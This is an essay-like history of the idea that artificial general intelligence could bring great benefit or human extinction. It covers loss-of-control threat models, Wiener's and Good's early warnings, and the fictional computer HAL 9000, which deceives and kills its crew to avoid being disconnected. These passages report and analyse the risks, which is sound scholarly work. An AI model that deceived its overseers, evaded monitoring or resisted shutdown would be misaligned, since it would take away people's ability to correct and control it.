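# The dual-use framing of artificial general intelligence and the influence of science fiction

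## What the dual-use framing says, and how stories could affect belief in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do. Since the late 1940s, people who build thinking machines have said that such a system could bring enormous benefit and could also cause human extinction. This is called the dual-use framing of AGI, after an older term for technology that has both peaceful and military uses. Novels and films about dangerous machines are older than the electronic computer, which raises the question of how much of the fear comes from stories and how much from evidence and argument.

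### The basic terms

Researchers do not agree on a definition of AGI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares several definitions. The one in OpenAI's founding charter is based on economic impact, while researchers who survey experts often ask about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems against it with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57%.

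AGI arrives sooner under a looser definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some commercial models already amount to a kind of AGI. She pointed out that Anthropic's model Claude programs about as well as the company's top engineers.

Superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. The British mathematician I. J. Good called it an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Extinction scenarios usually involve superintelligence. It is an assumption that AGI would lead to it, though leading developers share that assumption. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at the human level. They also find it plausible that AI systems doing research would help build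 better AI systems faster, which would speed up the research again.

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that AI ends the human species. This could happen through misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with an AI system that works as intended, as when a terrorist uses a model to help design a virus. It could also happen through loss of control, in which an AI system does harm by pursuing aims its makers did not intend and cannot correct. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They write that it requires a system that can undermine human control and tends to do so, and that people have deployed where it has the access and opportunity.

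Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what people want. It can fail even when nobody intends harm. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead. It had learned to reach a location, and the researchers could not have detected the mistake from its training results because the coin never moved during training.

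Loss of control does not have to end in extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists outcomes ranging from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers cases in which people passively cede control and no machine resists them.

### What "dual-use" meant before AI

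The dual-use idea is at least as old as the atomic bomb. In 1946 *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by a group advising the US government on the international control of atomic energy, said that developing atomic energy for peace and developing it for bombs are in much of their course "interchangeable and interdependent". A treaty that only outlawed the bomb would therefore depend on each nation's good faith. The group concluded unanimously that inspection alone offered no prospect of security. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors.

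The US National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a study of how American technical knowledge was reaching the Soviet Union, defines dual-use technologies as those with "both military and nonmilitary applications". Its examples include microelectronics, industrial robotics and cryptography. The National Academies record that CoCom, the body through which Japan and nearly all the NATO countries coordinated their export controls, already kept a list of dual-use items by then. It had separate lists for munitions and atomic energy, although atomic technology is now the textbook case of dual use.

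The 1982 study shows that the term is older than the 1990s, the date some recent accounts give. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) credits the US Office of Technology Assessment with the term, and Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, found no use of it before 1993.

Biologists encountered the dual-use problem in their own research. In 2001 Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox that killed all the ordinary mice they infected, including vaccinated ones, and 60% of mice with genetic resistance. The work might have helped to control plagues of rodents. But *Dual-use decision making* explains that poxviruses are genetically similar, so somebody might apply the same research to a pox that spreads among people. In 2004 the US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research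 in an Age of Terrorism* called this kind of case a "dual use dilemma", because the same techniques that serve human health could also serve a bioterrorist. Customs officers can stop a machine tool at the border, but the biologists were worried about knowledge, which scientists are ordinarily expected to share.

### Why AGI fits the term badly

In both older senses of dual use, somebody takes up a tool or a finding for a bad purpose. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes one definition that locates the researcher's dilemma in "the potential actions of others". Misuse of AI fits this well. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 introduced the category of "dual-use foundation models", and its examples included models that make it much easier for non-experts to acquire biological or nuclear weapons, as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) records.

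Loss of control does not fit the dual-use framing. The developer and every user may mean well, and the harm comes from behaviour that none of them chose, which is hard to call a "use". Shah and colleagues sort the dangers of AI by which party, if any, acts as the adversary, because the defences differ. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. Against misuse, a developer can vet customers, refuse dangerous requests and guard the model from thieves. These measures closely resemble export control, but they offer little protection from a system that its own developer no longer controls. For that danger, Shah and colleagues rely on better training and on treating the AI system as an untrusted insider.

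Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for preventing misalignment plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AGI that reliably does what people want is also more useful to someone who wants a massacre. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle.

Laboratory accidents in biology are a closer parallel to loss of control of an AI system, because neither requires anyone to intend harm. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, observe that the debate over risky research had largely moved from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse, to biosafety, which concerns accidents. The parallel is limited, since a virus does not make plans to evade the people trying to contain it. Misuse and loss of control can also overlap, for example if somebody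 deliberately released a highly autonomous system or instructed one to escape oversight.

Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that "dual-use" describes a technology's possible applications but gives no guidance on whether a particular use is right. Their subject is quantum technology, but calling AGI dual-use likewise gives no reason to build it or to stop.

### Claims that can come apart

In the dual-use framing, AGI would do very great good but could also end humanity, and both the benefit and the danger would come from the same capability. A system able to plan for months, use tools and delegate work could run a medical research programme. The same abilities would help it evade monitoring and keep running when people tried to shut it down.

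People accept these claims in different combinations. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-like texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, presents AI as a force for good if aligned and a probable catastrophe if not. The investor Marc Andreessen accepts the benefit but scorns the danger, and his manifesto claims that more technology can solve any material problem. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms to marginalised communities, sets aside predictions of both apocalypse and growth and asks who is suffering from AI now. One text per camp is a small sample, but it shows that people can believe in the benefit without believing in the danger.

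The claim that the same technology could save us or kill us is also open to doubt. Bengio and colleagues describe research that tries to build AI systems that pursue no goals of their own, by separating the ability to predict from the ability to act. If that worked, much of the scientific benefit might come without the capability that makes loss of control possible. The claim would then be true of one way of building AI, and developers could choose another.

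### How a story could change a belief about risk

Psychologists and media researchers have proposed several ways fiction might change people's beliefs, none of which requires people to mistake fiction for fact.

One way stories could affect belief is through ease of recall. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) examined how people judge frequency or probability by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to remember, but other factors also affect memory and cause systematic errors. Someone who watches a film about a plane crash may dread flying the next day, though flying is no more dangerous than before. There are no real cases of AI causing extinction, so a person who tries to recall an example will find only fictional ones.

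Cultivation is a slower process in which, according to the theory, long exposure to media stories shifts people's picture of reality towards those stories. A woman who has watched police dramas every evening for thirty years may think murder is common in her quiet town without being able to name an episode that persuaded her.

Stories can also change beliefs through absorption. A person absorbed in a story is following the characters and has little attention left for objections. For example, someone reading a novel about an innocent man on death row may finish it opposed to capital punishment without having seen any statistics or arguments.

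These routes need different tests. An effect of recall should weaken as the memory fades. Cultivation takes years, so a single laboratory screening cannot show it. Studies that instead compare heavy and light viewers have to rule out that fearful people choose frightening programmes. If absorption is at work, the most engrossed readers should change their minds the most.

A novel can improve its readers' beliefs by drawing attention to a real danger they had never considered. The problem is fictional evidence, which means treating an invented story, knowingly or not, as if it showed what is likely to happen. AI safety writers of the 2000s themselves warned against this.

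### What would count as a distortion

The most obvious charge against science fiction, that it gives people the wrong probability of AI catastrophe, is also the hardest to prove. An analyst can check a passenger's estimate of the risk of a plane crash against accident records, but there is no such record for human extinction by AI, and expert opinion does not supply a substitute. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find such an outcome plausible and others do not, and they call the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous". Reviews from the same year also differ in tone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, though it recommends continued monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes early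 signs suggesting that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern. An experiment could show that a film raised viewers' estimates from 5% to 10%, but not whether the new estimates were more accurate.

Science fiction may also make people too skeptical of a danger, since one that resembles a film can seem less credible for that reason alone. Andreessen's manifesto links worries about AI with Frankenstein and the Terminator, as Oldenburg and Papyshev point out, and uses the association to dismiss those worries.

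Stories can also convey the wrong kind of danger. Machines in films tend to have bodies and weapons, and they often hate people. Bengio and colleagues list capabilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight and an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers. The list does not include a robot body, and its definitions do not assume that the system is conscious or feels anything, so malice is unnecessary. Someone who pictures an armed robot may watch for the wrong warning signs, even if their estimate of the overall risk is sound.

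Some critics also suspect that films have drawn too much attention and effort towards rogue machines. Institutions have limited staff and money, and they already divide them differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that South Korea's AI Safety Institute counts loss of control as part of its job, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Critics can count the grants and newspaper columns devoted to rogue machines, but to call that share wrong, they also need a view of how much each danger deserves. That depends partly on the missing probability of loss of control and partly on how much weight to give people whom AI is harming today.

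Scholars of science and technology use the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared pictures of the future that steer institutions as well as individuals. The concept dates from 2009 and at first concerned national projects. Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne recount in *Shaping the future* that Sheila Jasanoff widened it in 2015 to cover "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Oldenburg and Papyshev extend it to feared futures, since pictures of AI risk also shape funding and regulation.

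## 1863 to 1965: novels, fables and the first warnings from computer pioneers

### Samuel Butler's machines

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines". Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer who had recently read *On the Origin of Species*, wrote it under a pseudonym. He argued that people were making their own successors. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, with people doing the selecting by keeping the better designs and improving them year after year. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would one day do for machines what intellect does for people.

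Butler expected the machines to keep humans alive, because they would still need people to build, feed and repair them. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and Butler suggested that people might even live better that way than they did in the wild. Still, he ended by calling for war to the death on machines of every sort. He wrote that if his readers found this impossible, it proved that their servitude had begun.

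Butler expanded the letter into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its English narrator crosses a mountain range into a country that has given up machinery, where his pocket watch horrifies the authorities and a museum displays broken engines. He learns that a scholar had once persuaded the Erewhonians that machines would supplant them. The scholar argues that people depend on machines so heavily that they would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more. People already work tending machines, he says, and their dependence grows in steps so small and profitable that no generation sees a reason to stop. A rival writer replies that machines are only extra limbs. A civil war over the question kills half the Erewhonians, and they destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they settled on by bargaining.

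It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. Some reviewers took the chapters as a joke at Darwin's expense, but Butler denied this in a preface to the second edition. In the novel, the Erewhonians destroy the machines before they can take over.

### Turing's two broadcasts

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, gave two BBC radio talks in 1951 about what intelligent machines would mean for people. Gonçalves (2023) quotes the main passages of both in *Irony with a Point*.

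In the first talk, which the BBC aired on 15 May, Turing argued that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do. Even if we kept such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said we would still feel humbled as a species. Pigs or rats could in theory overtake us too, but he said nobody worries about that because we have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote".

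Turing named the second talk "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". In it he assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow from building them. He expected great opposition, some of it religious and some from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought the intellectuals were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He expected the machines to soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

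The scholar in *Erewhon* expects machines to gain control because people come to depend on them, while Turing's machines get ahead by learning and by never losing what they have learned. Whether Turing's conclusion follows from his assumptions does not depend on Butler's novel. *Erewhon* gave the talk an ending that many educated British listeners would recognise. The book may have had more influence at an earlier stage, since Gonçalves traces the influence of Butler and Dickens in the way Turing conceived of an intelligent machine.

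Readers disagree about how seriously to take the forecast. Gonçalves reads it as satire with a serious purpose, aimed at intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. On this view, Turing meant the line about machines taking control to tease the listeners with the most to lose. He hoped that machines would overtake these intellectuals and make their work merely "mechanical", so that they became ordinary people. His learning machines would develop through their own experience, taught by individuals rather than large corporations or nation-states, and would help to spread power through society.

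The second talk singles out intellectuals, and Turing made the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, so it was not just a passing joke. His 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* also addresses the objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate. He guessed that this feeling was strongest among intellectual people, and suggested that they needed consolation more than an answer.

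The literal reading is more common among people who worry about AI. Muehlhauser (2012) includes the remark about taking control in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. The first talk supports this reading better than the second does. In it, Turing speaks of the whole species, gives a timescale, and calls the prospect "something which can give us anxiety", and there are no intellectuals in the passage for him to tease. The two readings partly agree, because Gonçalves also thinks Turing believed such machines were possible. They differ mainly on how Turing felt about the outcome. He seems to have meant the prediction and to have enjoyed some of its consequences. "Warning" is therefore a slightly awkward word for these talks, and neither passage mentions extinction.

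Citing Butler may also have helped protect Turing from criticism. In June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Turing's university in Manchester, had attacked the idea of thinking machines in a public lecture, saying that it eroded religious belief and lent itself to "political dogmas inimical to man's happiness". The two men were still arguing when they appeared together on the BBC in January 1952. If Turing expected that kind of reception, he had reason to call his theory heretical before anyone else did, and to link its most outrageous claim to a famous satire. But this is a guess about his motive, and the talk is equally consistent with Turing simply liking Butler.

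### Wiener in 1948: good, evil and the worst engineers

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the introduction to *Cybernetics* (1948), he wrote that the new science had great possibilities for good and evil, and that its founders could only hand it over to a world that had produced Belsen and Hiroshima.

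In 1948, Wiener worried mostly about what people would do with the machines. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, and he expected the next one to devalue the human brain, at least for routine decisions, until many people had nothing to sell that anyone would buy. He also feared that the new techniques would concentrate power among unscrupulous people. These concerns are close to the older sense of dual use, in which the danger depends on who uses the technology.

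Wiener thought that holding the work back would not help, because the techniques belonged to the age and scientists who suppressed them would leave the field to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". The founders of OpenAI later used a similar premise to argue that careful people should build AGI first. Wiener concluded only that scientists should explain to the public where the work was heading and keep their own research to subjects, such as physiology, that were remote from war and exploitation. He wrote that there was a very slight hope that the good would outweigh the harm.

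### Wiener in 1960: speed and purpose

Twelve years later, Wiener was worried about the machines themselves. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a lecture printed in *Science*, attacks the then-common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that somebody has not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and correct it. Because of this belief, he complained, people had "pooh-poohed" the danger and flatly contradicted Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Butler's machines had only had power, while the machines of 1960 could also communicate and, to some degree, think.

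His evidence was a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by a fixed formula, which gives set weights to pieces won or lost and to freedom of movement. IBM's learning program could also periodically stop playing, review its earlier games, and change the weights to those that best separated its wins from its losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. It was still clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout the game.

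That result refutes the claim that a machine can never outdo its maker. It is much weaker evidence of danger, since a checkers program has fixed rules and its programmer can switch it off at any time. Wiener needed a further argument to show that machines that surprise people could also harm them, and his argument was about speed. Even if people can in principle understand everything a machine does, they may take longer to understand it than the machine takes to act, and then any criticism they make "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". This could happen even if the machine were no more intelligent than a person. Wiener compared people in this position to a driver who cannot react before the car hits a wall.

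Turing's remedy had been to turn off the power at the right moment. Wiener did not mention Turing, but he explained why a working switch may not be enough. A patient with the disease locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles but fall over because he can no longer sense where his limbs are. Similarly, someone in charge of a very fast machine can have full power to stop it but no information about when he should.

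The other half of Wiener's argument concerns the machine's goal. He thought it likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Its programmers would have to use a war game with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might find a policy that counted as a victory under the rules but destroyed the nation.

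Wiener also gave a smaller example, in which a factory owner programs his bottle plant for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine does what he told it to do, without malfunction or malice. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. Researchers now treat this as part of the alignment problem.

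Wiener feared a machine with a badly chosen goal that acts too fast for anyone to notice the mistake in time. Either problem alone would do little harm. The bottle factory is a weak example of speed, because people would have six months to notice the pile of bottles, but the war machine would leave them perhaps a few minutes.

Wiener then turned to fables. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. Wiener added that even if the counter-spell had been somewhere in the master's library, the boy might have drowned while looking it up. In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" a man with three wishes asks for £200. An official from the factory where his son works comes to tell him that the machinery has killed the young man, and gives him £200 as consolation. The father wishes his son back, and when a ghost knocks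 at the door he has to use his last wish to send it away.

Wiener said that in all the tales "the agencies of magic are literal-minded". His argument does not depend on the tales. It is also supported by the checkers program, the gap in speed and the mismatch between what a machine is scored on and what people want. He also made the point without magic, saying that when two agencies foreign to each other work together without fully sharing a purpose, the results will be poor. One of the tales does not fit his description, because the genie in the *Arabian Nights* acts from malice, having vowed to kill whoever frees him, and is not taking an order literally.

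In 1960 Wiener had no real case of a machine that had caused a disaster by following its instructions too exactly, so the fables served in place of case histories. A reader who remembers the £200 will remember the danger, an example of the ease of recall that Tversky and Kahneman later studied. The enchanted broom and the bottle factory, which Wiener invented, are worth nothing as evidence. But they leave a sound picture of the danger, because someone who remembers them will look for a badly stated goal rather than a hateful machine.

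Wiener returned to Butler in a passage on slavery, where he argued that masters want slaves who are both clever and obedient, and that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have ended up running the household. Wiener wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw came nearer as machines improved. This is the least secure step in the lecture, because a slave resists out of wants he had before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener gave no reason why a machine should have wants of its own. His arguments from speed and purpose do not depend on machines having them.

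Wiener's practical advice had also changed since 1948, when he thought nobody could hold the work back. In 1960 he still did not ask anyone to stop, but he called it naive to assume that "the faster we rush ahead" to use new powers, the better. He said scientists had to use their imagination to work out where those powers might lead.

### Good's explosion, 1959 to 1965

The statistician I. J. Good worked under Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war. The two played chess and talked about intelligent machines, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. IBM hired Good for a few weeks over the winter of 1958 to 1959, partly to assess the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, according to the IEEE Computer Society's short biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*.

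Good gave IBM a lecture in December 1958, and the company issued it the next June as a report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the report is about nerve cells and the difficulty of finding out what the Perceptron could do. On the last page, Good predicted that once somebody had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Whether this led "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

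That sentence contains the full dual-use framing, since both outcomes come from the same capability. It attributes the danger to the machines' aims and does not mention malicious users, so it is about loss of control. Good thought the change would be abrupt, because an artificial brain would be of little use until it was close to the critical size. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989.

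Good cited no fiction in the lecture, and the closest he came to describing a monster was a joke about a large steel lobster wandering around Westchester County. Stories may still have influenced him, since people seldom cite the novels they read, but he could set out the whole argument without them. Barrat dates the idea to talks Good gave in 1962, after his work on the Perceptron, but Good gave the IBM lecture almost four years earlier. In 1962, when Good wrote of an "explosive" development in science, he referred readers to a book review he had published in 1951.

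*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good's 1962 essay, is more cheerful. It describes a route to the intelligence explosion that starts with the hard part, building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce the intelligence of a human baby, and a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it for a larger and more economical design.

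This time Good foresaw unemployment, as well as overpopulation because medicine would eliminate disease. He expected the machines to help with both. He also feared that separate machines might come into conflict, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would presumably hold a summit conference by satellite and decide to merge, which he offered as a possible route to world government. "Oracles of the world unite!" he added. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

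It is hard to know how much of this Good meant. His proposal for a single machine resembles the plans of the late 1940s for international control of atomic energy, except that the merger depends entirely on what the machines want. The earlier plans did not have this difficulty because a uranium plant has no intentions of its own. Good presumed that the machines would want to merge.

### The argument of 1965

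Good's best-known statement came three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

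It follows from Good's definition that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, but an intelligence explosion requires a further premise that Good left out. Improvements must not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. If the first machine needs a year to design its successor and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations will fit into two years. If each takes twice as long instead, the tenth redesign alone will take 512 years. The definition does not establish which case is closer to the truth.

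In a 1962 essay, Good called it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling at the human level, though he allowed that he might be wrong. An editor added a note with a different objection, that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks dated, but the objection applies equally to the problem of designing better machines.

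Good also answered the objection that the project was pointless. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would indeed be uneconomical, but that doubling the spending would probably produce ultraintelligence. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make it redundant.

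Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date but closer about the design, since he expected a very large artificial neural network that learned by reinforcement and handled language very well.

The paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good did not explain why. Barrat supposes that he was thinking of the arms race, pollution and war, which seems likely for a man writing just after the Cuban missile crisis. Good's famous conclusion is that people will never have to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the conclusion often drop this condition.

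This proviso is odd because the machine that people need to control is also supposed to tell them how to control it. They can trust its advice only if it is already docile. Otherwise, the advice may be worthless or harmful. In 1959 Good had at least named an aim to build in from the start, but in 1965 he left the problem to the machine. A charitable reading is that people need only make the first machine docile for long enough to ask it how to control later, more powerful ones, but they would still have to control the first one without such help.

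Immediately after the proviso, Good wrote that it was "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He also mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The 1962 essay contains the same objection and much the same answer without mentioning a story, so the objection may have come from fiction, or Good may have remembered the story afterwards.

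Good tried to distance his ideas from science fiction rather than use it as cover. He conceded that his remarks might strike some readers as fanciful, but insisted that to him they were "very real and urgent, and worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". He credited novelists with noticing the point first and complained that scientists had left it to them.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

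Good moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and stayed until he retired. According to the university, he advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. After Good died in 2009, Barrat visited Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, who recalled that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She gave Barrat a copy of a biographical note that Good had written in 1998, when he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody had read the note out at the ceremony.

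In the passage that Barrat prints, Good writes about himself in the third person. He quotes the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, says he wrote it during the Cold War, and adds that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He also writes that he "thinks we are lemmings" and that international competition keeps people from preventing the machines from taking over.

Only part of the account can be checked. The IEEE Computer Society confirms the award and the year, and its citation praises Good's work on early computers. Neither of the society's two biographies of him mentions a change of mind. In 2005 Virginia Tech reissued the first pages of the 1965 paper as a technical report, and Good's opening sentence still included "survival", though a reprint would naturally keep the original wording. The only evidence for the revision is therefore one unpublished document,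 which came from a close friend and was quoted by Barrat in a book arguing that superintelligence is likely to end badly. The wording does sound like Good, and nothing in the other records contradicts it.

It was also less of a reversal than Barrat suggests when he says he had always counted Good among the optimists. Good had mentioned extermination alongside Utopia in 1959, and in 1965 he had left open whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) stresses both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good still expected within a few decades, and proposes that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers.

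## 1966 to 2000: films made with researchers' advice, and the Terminator

### Good, Minsky and the making of HAL

In 1965 Good complained that scientists had left the subject of ultraintelligent machines to science fiction. A year later he was helping with a science-fiction film, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick was making with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Kubrick wanted to open it with scientists talking to the camera, so that audiences would not expect another film about bug-eyed monsters. According to *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic* (Barnes, 2005), the production interviewed 21 people in 1966, including Good. They talked mainly about life on other planets, but some discussed "ultra-intelligent" computers that might have personality traits. Good still held that view in 2005, when he said that his Windows 98 computer told lies and that people would call a human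 who behaved that way neurotic.

Kubrick cut the interviews before the film came out, but transcripts survive. In the transcripts that Scraps from the Loft reprints, the physicist Gerald Feinberg hoped that the superintelligent machine would not literally be "mankind's last invention", a phrase very close to Good's. He disagreed with people who feared that such machines might decide humans were unnecessary, because he thought a machine had only the motives people gave it. F. C. Durant of the Smithsonian Institution could imagine machines with emotions, which might then develop neuroses and need rest. The physicist Freeman Dyson doubted that electronics would ever come close to a human mind.

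Marvin Minsky, who helped to found AI research and worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave more practical advice. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, recorded in 2011, he recalls that Kubrick came to see what computer graphics could do and later invited him to the studio. Kubrick told him little about the story but wanted the background to be right, and asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected their voices to be very good but doubted that they would understand much of what they said. The film went well beyond this prediction, since HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship, understands everything and can even read lips. HAL commits its first murder by steering one of the ship's small pods at an astronaut. In *I created part of 2001*, Minsky says that he sketched mechanical hands for the pods on the back of an envelope,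 and that Kubrick built exactly those.

Good's contribution to HAL is harder to establish. Virginia Tech's archivists presume that the computer owed much to him but do not say what. The IEEE Computer Society notes that Clarke credited both advisers in his novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the book, Minsky and Good discover in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically, which makes HAL possible.

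There is no sign that either man suggested HAL's murders. Kubrick wrote in September 1965 that the production was "badly in need of a mad computer expert", according to Cinephilia & Beyond's *We are badly in need of a mad computer expert*. By August 1966 he was worried about IBM, which had advised him on HAL, and he asked whether the company knew the story was about "a psychotic computer", according to Robertson's *Does IBM know that one of the main themes of the story*. The researchers seem to have made HAL more believable, but Kubrick and Clarke probably came up with its crimes.

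David Stork, a computer vision scientist who edited a book about HAL, writes that *2001* deeply influenced him and most of his colleagues in AI and related fields. He says the film, and indirectly Minsky, led him to a career in science.

### Why HAL kills

HAL is taking a crew of five to Jupiter, three of them in hibernation. It reports a fault in a part that turns out to work. The two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting the computer, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole and the three sleepers and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman forces his way in and disconnects it.

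The film barely explains HAL's behaviour. Kubrick gradually removed the original narration, as Gelmis recounts in *The Film Director as Superstar*, and the finished film has about 40 minutes of dialogue in two hours and 40 minutes. Clarke's novel does give a reason. HAL was built to be accurate and open, but the mission's planners ordered it to hide the mission's true purpose from Bowman and Poole. Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, quotes the passage in which "the conflict between truth, and concealment of truth" slowly destroys HAL's integrity and it begins to make mistakes. LitCharts' *2001*, a study guide, adds that HAL might still have coped if the astronauts had not threatened to disconnect it, which it understood as death. The 1984 sequel film blames the White House. In a scene that USC's *2001* transcribes, HAL's creator says that it "was told to lie by people who find it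 easy to lie".

Kubrick's explanation was different. Far Out's *Stanley Kubrick's astute prediction regarding the future of AI* quotes him as saying that HAL had an emotional crisis "because he could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". HAL does not kill out of malice in either account. Clarke's is closer to Wiener's warning about the purpose people put into a machine, because in it HAL's makers gave it conflicting orders without noticing.

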